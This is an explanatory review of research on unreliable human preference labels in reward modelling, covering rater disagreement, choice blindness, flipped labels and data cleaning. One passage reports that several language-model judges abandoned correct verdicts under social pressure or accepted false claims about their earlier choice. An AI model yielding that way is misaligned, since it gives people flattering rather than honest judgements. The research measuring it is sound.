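In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement between raters in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored the answers in each. The researchers called a pair divided if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The standard public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so its users would see less disagreement than there was.

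Three of the researchers then read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on and noted likely causes, often more than one for each pair. Length and detail were the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and prompts with more than one valid interpretation to 20% and 22%. In one such case, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and one answer described such a server while the other started acting like one. Errors contributed to 14% and 24%, and raters may have missed them or disagreed about how serious they were.

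Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, since they inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers. They also agreed only moderately with one another when classifying those causes (kappa of about 0.6). The datasets contain only one judgement per person for each pair, so they can't show whether someone would make the same choice again the next day.

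### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test-retest experiment. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later | Consistency |
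|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they knew what they had wanted, and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. Even so, people did not repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences. The study counted a repeat as consistent only if the person preferred the same answer, so a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent.

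The sample is too small to give precise rates. The 95% interval runs from about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from about 41% to 74% for slight ones, so the difference between the rates could be due to chance. The 75 judgements came from only ten people, and accounting for that would widen both intervals.

Raters can be much more consistent when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. They later saw some pairs again with the answers in reverse order, and no score changed by more than one point. But one point is a fairly large margin on that scale, and the raters did not have to decide which answer was better.

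### Identical replies with different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the responses used in RLHF may not express preferences at all. They searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In the first, PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

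The researchers used software to find similar prompts and called a person's ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to exactly the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

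The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference to report. Most of these involved greetings, thanks or simple facts. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to careless reading or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

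These labels are interpretations, since they depend largely on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The score a reply deserves may also depend on the earlier conversation. For example, "You're welcome" may deserve a higher score after good advice than after bad advice, even if the last two messages are identical.

No prompt appears twice in PluriHarms, so the researchers looked at seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. On those three, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings of these two prompts also differed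 by 15 points, a gap that adding more raters would not remove. However, some people may reasonably have thought that the first request was worse.

### How far the evidence from ratings goes

The study does not show how often people contradict themselves, because its 44 cases include only people who changed their scores by at least 15 points, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Of the 136 pairs in PRISM that they first counted as inconsistent, only 65 had identical replies, and giving different scores to different replies is not a sign of inconsistency.

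The 15-point threshold is also fairly low. The researchers chose it because it was about one standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. If those changes follow a bell curve, about a third will exceed 15 points.

The data are ratings, which may vary more than comparisons. Someone who rates the same greeting 10 and then 100 may be using the scale differently each time but still reliably prefer that greeting to a rude one.

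Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how inconsistent raters affect a group's verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts by theme and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. The half of raters who varied less gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers also took repeated samples of five raters and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

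Their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. Keeping only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts (7%). Together these make 18.7%, close to the 18.6% figure. Many of the prompts were borderline by design, so their verdicts were easy to change.

Variation in a person's ratings within a theme is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts with different levels of harm, so a person who carefully distinguishes mild from severe ones may appear less consistent than someone who rates every prompt on a topic at 90. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve one.

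Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that better statistical models of noise could handle these inconsistencies. They reply that a model with more parameters would still treat a meaningless answer and a preference that depends on wording as the same kind of error, although the first should be dropped and the second calls for better questions. They add that the less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings, which random noise would not explain. This second reply depends on the doubtful measure of consistency.

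Inconsistencies remained among raters who passed attention checks, and how often they occurred depended on the type of content and its wording. Both findings are evidence against the objection that the raters were simply inattentive. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a project couldn't screen out inconsistent raters by background.

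They answer the objection that current systems work well enough by arguing that systematic effects may not average out, though they accept that the consequences for trained models are unknown. They also concede that human feedback may become less important as training relies more on answers that a program can check, but they expect it to remain central to safety, personalisation and evaluation.

Cost is a weaker objection to repeating items, since repeating 5% of them would add an estimated $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeated items would measure test-retest consistency directly, but they would not reveal a rater who consistently misreads the criterion.

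### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Wu tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choice after they make it. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For four of each person's pairs, 200 in total, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

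People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people did not object to any. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people failed to detect 87% of swaps.

One pair of answers addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that explained the connection with Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

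| Reason given after a swap | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the displayed answer was not the one chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the displayed answer | 42 | 21% |
| Matches the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

The third row suggests that many people still remembered why they made their original choice, though they did not object to the swap. Only the 42 cases in the second row show someone clearly defending the answer they had rejected. Language models first sorted the cases, and Wu reports that people then checked the sorting.

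The software recorded each choice before the swap, so the swap did not make the original label wrong. The experiment shows that people are poor at noticing a false record of their choice. It does not measure how often they would choose differently if asked again, because no one judged the same pair twice. Wu acknowledges that ordinary raters usually don't have to write reasons, and that many rating tools keep both answers on the screen. Participants' original choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, which is stronger evidence that these labels are unreliable or the pairs are close.

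Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges on 200 pairs. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time. The models could reread their earlier replies, which made the task much easier than it was for people. When the earlier reply contained the choice without reasons, four models accepted the claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%.

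Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. About half of the 13 models with valid data switched at least 91% of the time. A coding mistake invalidated the data for the other two models. The models are older or smaller than today's best ones, so these rates may not apply to current judges.

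### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In the last experiment, Wu randomly swapped some of the 160,800 labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data. The table shows results for the smaller size.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy on unaltered test labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Swapping half the labels makes them random, and accuracy falls to chance. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrinks with far fewer swaps. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu argues that developers who check only accuracy will miss this decline.

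However, label errors can shrink the difference in scores without damaging the reward model. Suppose 90% of raters prefer one answer to another, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a difference of 2.2. If someone randomly swaps 16% of the labels, only 77% of them will favour that answer, and the correct difference for the new labels is 1.2. A reward model that learns this smaller difference has fitted the labels correctly and still ranks the answers in the right order.

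Wu therefore also tested the reward models with best-of-N selection, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit shrank as the share of wrong labels grew. When half the labels were swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, although the scores the reward model gave them kept rising with the number of answers. Wu judged the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test does not show whether people would have noticed the decline.

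When Wu swapped 30% of labels on the pairs with the smallest score differences, the reward models lost nearly all of their signal, but swapping the same number on the clearest pairs did much less harm. Software chose all these swaps, so the fact that people missed 91% of them in the first experiment does not show how many labels in a real dataset are wrong.

### Do the differences between people last?

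If disagreement reflects lasting differences, a person's past judgements should predict their later ones better than the group's average does. Li and colleagues tested this in *PluriHarms* by showing GPT-4.1 how 100 prompts had been rated and having it predict each person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings and 19.6 when it was given the person's own. Twelve other language models also did better with the person's own ratings.

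People's ratings therefore follow a personal pattern, though an error of nearly 20 points leaves much unexplained. Part of the pattern may come from how people use the scale. Someone who rates everything 20 points above average is easier to predict from their own ratings, but would make the same choices as everyone else in a comparison. The ratings do not show whether the pattern lasts for weeks or months.

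Demographic and psychological traits were a poor substitute for a person's own ratings, explaining about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The features of the prompts explained 27%. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated people tended to give lower ones.

A better test would measure how often raters repeat their own choices and how often they agree with one another on the same pairs. If they repeat their choices 90% of the time but agree with one another 70% of the time, much of their disagreement reflects lasting differences between them. If both figures are 70%, there is no need to assume lasting differences. None of these studies allows that comparison. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* all judged different questions, and *PluriHarms* has no repeated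 items.

### What one averaged reward represents

Most reward models give an answer the same score for everyone. Zhang and colleagues found that such models often score one answer clearly higher than another even when people have no clear preference. One leading reward model gave the answer it scored higher an 84% chance of being preferred, on average, when raters agreed, and still gave it a 76% chance when most raters had called a tie.

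In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The estimates are guesses about other people, so they only roughly measure what a larger group would choose.

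Even a reward model that predicts a group's choices perfectly can lead to a language model that serves many of the group's members poorly. Suppose that 60% of people prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and everyone supplies the same number of labels. The Bradley-Terry formula gives short answers a reward advantage of 0.41, which matches the split. If a language model starts out writing short answers half the time, training with the usual penalty at β = 1 raises this to 60%. A weaker penalty, β = 0.1, raises it to 98%, so the people who prefer long answers almost never get them.

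The average also leaves out how much people care. If raters only choose a side, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so 60 people who barely notice the difference outweigh 40 who care a great deal. Raters who supply more labels also have more influence on the reward.

Sometimes no single score for each answer can represent the group's preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

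Learning separate rewards for different people could address lasting differences in taste, but it would not help if raters had only understood the question differently. For example, 60% of raters might take "helpful" to mean informative and 40% might take it to mean comforting. A personalised system would then learn each rater's interpretation of the word, even though all of them might want information when asking about tax and comfort after a bereavement.

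## How much do inconsistent comparisons harm the reward, and what helps?

Collecting more comparisons mostly makes up for raters' random errors. A bias that raters share does more damage, because extra comparisons only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. Researchers have mostly tried remedies for random errors, and they tested many of these remedies on errors that a program had added.

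### What random errors do

Suppose that a share p of people prefer the first option in a pair, and that each label has a chance e of showing the opposite of what the rater meant. A label for the first option comes either from a rater who prefers it and records that correctly, or from a rater who prefers the second option and slips:

P(label favours option 1) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

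Subtracting ½ from both sides shows what happens to an option's lead over an even split:

P(label favours option 1) − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If e is below 50%, the more popular option still gets more than half of the labels on average, so the ranking stays the same. But that option's lead shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size.

Chance variation in a vote share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. At an error rate of e, each label on a near-tied pair therefore carries (1 − 2e)² of the information it would carry without errors. At the 16% error rate estimated earlier for InstructGPT's raters, that fraction is 0.68², or about 0.46, so a project needs about 2.2 times as many labels as it would without errors.

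| Labels flipped | A 60–40 preference becomes | Information left in a near-tied comparison | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59–41 | 81% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 58–42 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 16% | 57–43 | 46% | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 55–45 | 25% | 4 times |
| 30% | 54–46 | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 52–48 | 4% | 25 times |

If people split 60–40 on a pair, a majority vote needs about 65 error-free labels to identify the more popular option 95% of the time. If 16% of the labels are flipped, it needs about 145. A reward model needs far fewer labels per pair because it pools evidence from similar pairs, but errors increase that number in a similar way.

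Large differences in reward shrink more than small ones. With 16% of labels flipped, a true difference of 0.4 becomes 0.27, a difference of 3 becomes 1.4, and a difference of 6 becomes 1.6. So if raters compare a good answer with a poor one and with a terrible one, their labels barely distinguish the poor answer from the terrible one. Error rates may also vary by subject. If raters err more often on mathematics than on tone, the reward model will learn smaller differences in mathematics, and training will put too much weight on tone.

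### What a shared bias does

Suppose one answer is better than another by 0.5 on the reward scale, but the worse answer is longer and raters unconsciously add 1.0 for its length. They see the worse answer as 0.5 better, so under the Bradley-Terry model it wins 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62% of comparisons, no matter how many labels the project collects.

Majority voting makes this error more common. A single rater picks the worse answer 62% of the time, a majority of five picks it 72% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it more than 99% of the time. Software can look for the contradictory labels that random errors produce, but it can miss the errors of biased raters because they may agree with one another.

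### Robots trained on flipped answers

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured the harm from random errors by flipping a simulated rater's answers at fixed rates. They trained robots with their own error-resistant method, described below. The walking scores in the table are out of 1,000, and the button-pressing figures are success rates.

| Task | Comparisons | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 20% flipped, twice the comparisons | 30% flipped, twice the comparisons |
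|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 894 | 741 |
| Four-legged walking | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 477 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 93.4% | 80.0% |

The formula for near-tied pairs predicts that offsetting a rise in flipped answers from 10% to 20% takes 1.8 times as many comparisons, and offsetting a rise from 10% to 30% takes four times as many. The walking results fit this prediction, since doubling the comparisons made up for nearly all of the harm at 20% but only part of it at 30%. The averages come from five runs that varied widely, so the close match at 20% may be partly luck.

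Wu's reward models for text lost little accuracy with 30% of labels swapped, probably because they had 160,800 comparisons and could still learn enough after losing much of the information. A robotics project with 500 comparisons can lose less information before accuracy falls.

### Finding suspect labels during training

Cheng and colleagues' method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual exceptions. A label that strongly contradicts the reward model's current prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong. The method has four steps:

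1. Before any comparisons arrive, the agent explores and earns a reward for reaching positions unlike those it has already visited. The reward model learns to predict this exploration reward, which gives it a better start than random numbers.
2. The software calculates the cross-entropy loss for each label.
3. The reward model trains on labels whose loss is below a threshold. The threshold is looser early on, because correct labels can look surprising when the agent's behaviour is new.
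4. The software reverses any label with a loss above 6.9, meaning that the reward model gave the choice less than a one-in-1,000 chance. It ignores labels that fall between the two limits.

The researchers compared this method with simpler remedies by adding each to PEBBLE, an existing learning method. A simulated rater supplied the answers, and 30% of them were flipped.

| Method | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Using a hammer |
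|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Treating every label as 95% certain | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Limiting the loss from any one label | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| Dropping the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| *RIME* | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Dropping the most surprising labels gives much of the benefit by itself on three of the four tasks. On two-legged walking, the early training on exploration rewards also matters. Filtering without that training scored 457, and the training without filtering scored 483.

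In the much smaller human test, five students with no background in robotics compared 100 pairs of clips to teach the one-legged robot a backflip. The researchers told them only the goal. Their answers disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward on nearly 40% of pairs, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE.

If those disagreements had been random flips, 100 comparisons would have been worth about four error-free ones on near-tied pairs. The disagreements were therefore probably not random. The students may have disagreed with the formula mainly where the clips differed little, or they may have judged backflips by a standard that the formula leaves out. With only one task and five students, we can't tell which explanation is right.

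The method depends on the reward model's early predictions being mostly right. If most raters favour long answers, the model will learn that preference first, and the method will then treat a label that correctly favours a short answer as a mistake.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Software can also judge raters instead of individual labels. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), each rater has a reliability β between −1 and 1, and the chance of choosing option 1 is

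P(option 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

If the rewards differ by 2, a rater with reliability β = 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, one with β = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0 guesses. A negative β means the rater tends to choose the worse option. The software starts with rough estimates of the rewards and of each rater's reliability. It uses the rewards to update the reliabilities, then re-estimates the rewards with more weight on the more reliable raters, and repeats until the estimates settle.

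Shejole and colleagues tested this on two datasets of crowd workers' comparisons with known answers. In one, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgements about which of two faces looked older. In the other, 624 people made about 11,800 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often each method ordered a pair correctly.

| Method | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
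| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | 79.2% | 69.6% |
| CrowdBT, an older reliability model | 79.2% | 70.0% |

The gains are small, perhaps because the face dataset already excluded workers who failed on pairs with an obvious age gap. The researchers then added artificial spammers to the face data, including some that answered at random, always picked the same side of the screen or deliberately chose the wrong face. As the spammers' share rose to 44%, plain Bradley-Terry got much worse, while the methods that estimate rater reliability still performed well. These methods may therefore add little for a project that screens its raters, but could help an open crowdsourcing project much more.

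These tests rank a fixed set of faces or passages, each compared many times. A reward model for text has to score answers that no one has compared, and Shejole and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

FactorBT, an older model in the same comparison, can address some systematic biases. It estimates how much each rater responds to features that should not matter, such as an item's position on the screen, and separates the effect of those features from the reward. It ordered 69.5% of passage pairs correctly. In principle, a project could treat length the same way, but only if the designers are sure length should not matter, since users may have good reasons to want a longer answer.

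Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a reliability model for chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers and click on the one they prefer. A company can't ask users test questions with known answers. Cai and Li therefore suggest generating the two answers with different language models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users choose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time, someone who chooses it 50% of the time is probably clicking at random. In their formula,

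P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user picks the stronger model, and η is this user's attentiveness. This matches the formula for flipped labels, with η = 1 − 2e.

In one test, 400 simulated users made 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Keeping only the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness raised the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by 1 to 6 percentage points. When the same language model wrote both answers, filtering didn't help, because attentive and inattentive users then made the same pattern of choices.

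Real users may have different tastes, which makes the estimates harder to interpret. Cai and Li point out that an attentive user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time leaves the same record as a user with η = 0.2 who would always prefer it if they paid attention. They avoid the problem by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone. Without that assumption, the filter could remove careful readers who often liked the weaker model's style.

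### Allowing for errors in the loss

Software can allow for a certain share of wrong labels, e, without identifying which ones are wrong. The reward model predicts p, the chance that a careful rater prefers option 1, and the software converts this to e + (1 − 2e)p before comparing it with the recorded label. The reward model then no longer has to shrink the differences between its rewards to account for the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which is the same as setting e to 5%.

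The correction requires a good estimate of the error rate, e. If 70% of labels favour one answer and e is set to 16%, the corrected estimate is that 79% of raters prefer it. If raters made no mistakes and 30% really do prefer the other answer, the correction exaggerates the majority.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compared this kind of correction with methods that leave labels out. They converted scores for single answers into good or bad labels, then flipped some of the labels. On HelpSteer, a human-labelled dataset, the mean squared error on unaltered labels was 0.083 without correction, 0.080 with a classic loss correction and 0.063 with their own method, SelectiveRM.

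SelectiveRM compares each label with the reward model's scores for answers with similar content. If those scores are high, a "bad" label is hard to match with them, so SelectiveRM can leave it out. The method worked best when it left out about the same share of labels as the researchers had flipped, but in an ordinary project nobody knows the share of wrong labels.

Software estimates of the share of inconsistent comparisons can be misleading. Pan and colleagues used a program that flagged 4% of labels in HelpSteer and 39% in HH-RLHF as suspect. But they counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice its number of pairs, so the program apparently assessed each answer separately. It could then have flagged a correct label when a good answer lost to a better one.

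### Several labels for one pair

Researchers can also ask several people to judge the same pair, as Stiennon and colleagues did. But with a fixed budget, labels on new pairs may be more useful. If each rater errs 16% of the time, the majority label of three raters carries 74% as much information as an error-free label. Single labels on three different pairs carry 46% each, or 139% in total.

Repeated labels are also useful because they show how divided people are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using them. If three out of four raters prefer an answer, training can aim for a predicted probability of 75%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1. Or training can use only the fact that the answer won, in which case the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and the label sets no limit on the difference.

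The researchers trained small reward models on both kinds of label and tested them on RewardBench and on Chatbot Arena votes. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the vote. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25.

| Training data and label | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on votes | Brier score on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
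| MultiPref, share of raters | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority only | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, share of raters | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority only | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

The accuracy results are mixed, but majority labels made the reward models overconfident about the votes. In reinforcement learning, quality also dropped rapidly with the reward model fitted to MultiPref's majority labels, and held up better with the one fitted to vote shares. A separate reward model scored the quality, so it is unclear how much people would have noticed.

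Fang and colleagues' own method predicts both an average reward and a variance for each answer, so it can represent disagreement directly. With MultiPref data, it raised RewardBench accuracy to as much as 82.1%. But it also learned from coarse quality labels from other models, which could explain some of the gain.

A rater can express uncertainty by saying how strongly they prefer an answer. Training could then aim for a 90% probability that the preferred answer is better when the rater says "much better" and 60% when they say "slightly better", or require a larger reward difference for the stronger preference. This makes sense if strong preferences are more reliable. The small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests they are, but the difference could be due to chance. People may also mean different things by "much better", so a project would need to check how each rater uses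 the scale.

### Cleaning a dataset before training

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 ways of cleaning comparison data. Some methods use GPT-4o or reward models to find suspect labels, while others select pairs by features such as prompt complexity. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets and trained the same small Llama model on each version. For seven versions, the table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers.

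| Treatment of suspect pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models disagree with the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse if most disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Reverse if all six disagree | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
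| Remove if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse if GPT-4o disagrees | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Of the 13 methods, only removing the pairs that most reward models disputed raised the score on all four datasets. Removing pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels, which does not help if neither answer should be preferred. Yeh and Li read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions and requests for product descriptions that gave no information about the product.

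Some of the results are hard to explain. The majority rule removes every pair whose label most of the six reward models disagree with, so it removes all the pairs that the unanimous rule does, and more. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous rule halved the score and the majority rule raised it by a third. Differences between training runs may affect the scores as much as the cleaning does.

Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare answers from models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data, and reported how often the cleaned version won or tied. This measure favours cleaning, since two identical models would tie every time and score 100%. Human judges checked only 50 items. The main scores come from a reward model, so the best method may have scored highest partly because reward models tend to agree with each other. The same problem affected the claims that model labels beat human ones.

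The benchmark also included rDPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. On uncleaned data, it scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Cleaning the data improved its scores, but they stayed below those of ordinary DPO on uncleaned data. These results come from one set of training settings, so they don't rule out that corrected losses can help, but they show that such losses don't always help with real data.

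An earlier study by the same group examined what was wrong with the labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with the rankings of eight reward models. All eight rankings contradicted 7% of the labels, and between five and seven contradicted another 19%. Three people then judged 160 pairs again and explained their choices, with the option of calling both answers good or both bad.

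The researchers used these explanations to identify six causes of unreliable labels: plain mistakes, differences in taste, different criteria, different thresholds for the same criterion, pairs in which both answers were harmful, and pairs in which both were irrelevant or false. Plain mistakes accounted for 64% of the cases in which all eight reward models and most of the new judges disagreed with the original label. In one such mistake, a user who already liked board games asked for other date ideas, and the original rater chose the answer that suggested board games again. When the new judges disagreed with one another, the usual causes were differences in taste, criteria and thresholds.

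Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed the labels that all eight reward models disputed. In the harmlessness data, where both answers were often bad, they also removed the pairs that most of the models disputed. They kept the other disputed pairs to preserve differences in taste. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged the resulting model equal to or better than one trained on the original data. Accuracy on held-out labels rose from 72% to 83%, but the 83% was measured on cleaned labels, which are easier to predict. Neither figure measures whether people liked the answers more.

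### When disagreement is worth keeping

Labels on a near-tied pair can be very informative for a reward model, because they show that the two answers deserve almost the same reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one label gives about a reward difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for a 90–10 split and 0.01 for a 99–1 split. A project that keeps only pairs on which everyone agrees can learn which answer is better, but very little about how much better.

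Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with human labels. They took comparisons judged by more than one person from Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summary data and made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the spread predicted held-out human choices most accurately, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate.

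They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

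The high-agreement set was best for factual consistency, perhaps because raters agree about clear factual errors. The set with a spread of agreement levels was best for coherence and relevance, which involve finer judgement. The random set had the highest average across the four qualities, and its mix of agreement levels was close to that of the spread set. The study therefore supports keeping pairs with a mix of agreement levels, but gives little reason to prefer a balanced mix to a random one.

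Gooding and Mansoor also trained summarisers with the four reward models, and the one trained on the spread gave the best results. They measured this with ROUGE, which is a poor guide to what people prefer. But Metcalf and colleagues found something similar with robots: training on high-agreement pairs worked less well than training on random pairs on two of three tasks.

Near-ties may still be useful, despite the poor results for the lowest-agreement set. If 22 raters split 11 to 11 and the software records a winner, the label indicates a preference that the raters did not have as a group. Recording the even split would preserve the information.

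Cleaning the data can also remove a minority's preferences. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, software that treats disagreement with the reward model as an error will mark the minority's 40% of labels as suspect. If it removes those labels, everyone in the remaining data will appear to prefer short answers. If it reverses them, the data will also include preferences that nobody expressed. A rater-reliability model can have a similar effect by giving low weight to raters with unusual tastes.

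### Practices that studies with human labels support

Projects should keep a mix of easy and difficult pairs. The results for summaries and simulated robots, both from human comparisons, don't support training only on the pairs with the most agreement.

If several people have judged a pair, it is better to keep every vote and train on the share who preferred each answer. Fang and colleagues' reward models made better probability estimates on real votes when trained this way, though they did not always predict the preferred answer more often.

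Raters should be able to say that both answers are bad. The people who relabeled HH-RLHF often used this option for the harmlessness data, where a forced choice between two harmful answers would have been arbitrary. They also agreed that many of the labels flagged by all eight reward models were wrong, so it makes sense to have a person recheck such labels. The evidence for reversing them automatically is weaker, because models did the grading.

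For biases that most raters share, clearer instructions are more promising than cleaning the data. Stiennon and colleagues' trained raters agreed closely with the researchers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed how people compared clips by training them or rewording the question. To test whether instructions have removed a bias towards length, a project could have experts judge a sample of pairs, then check how often ordinary raters choose the shorter answer when the experts judged it better.
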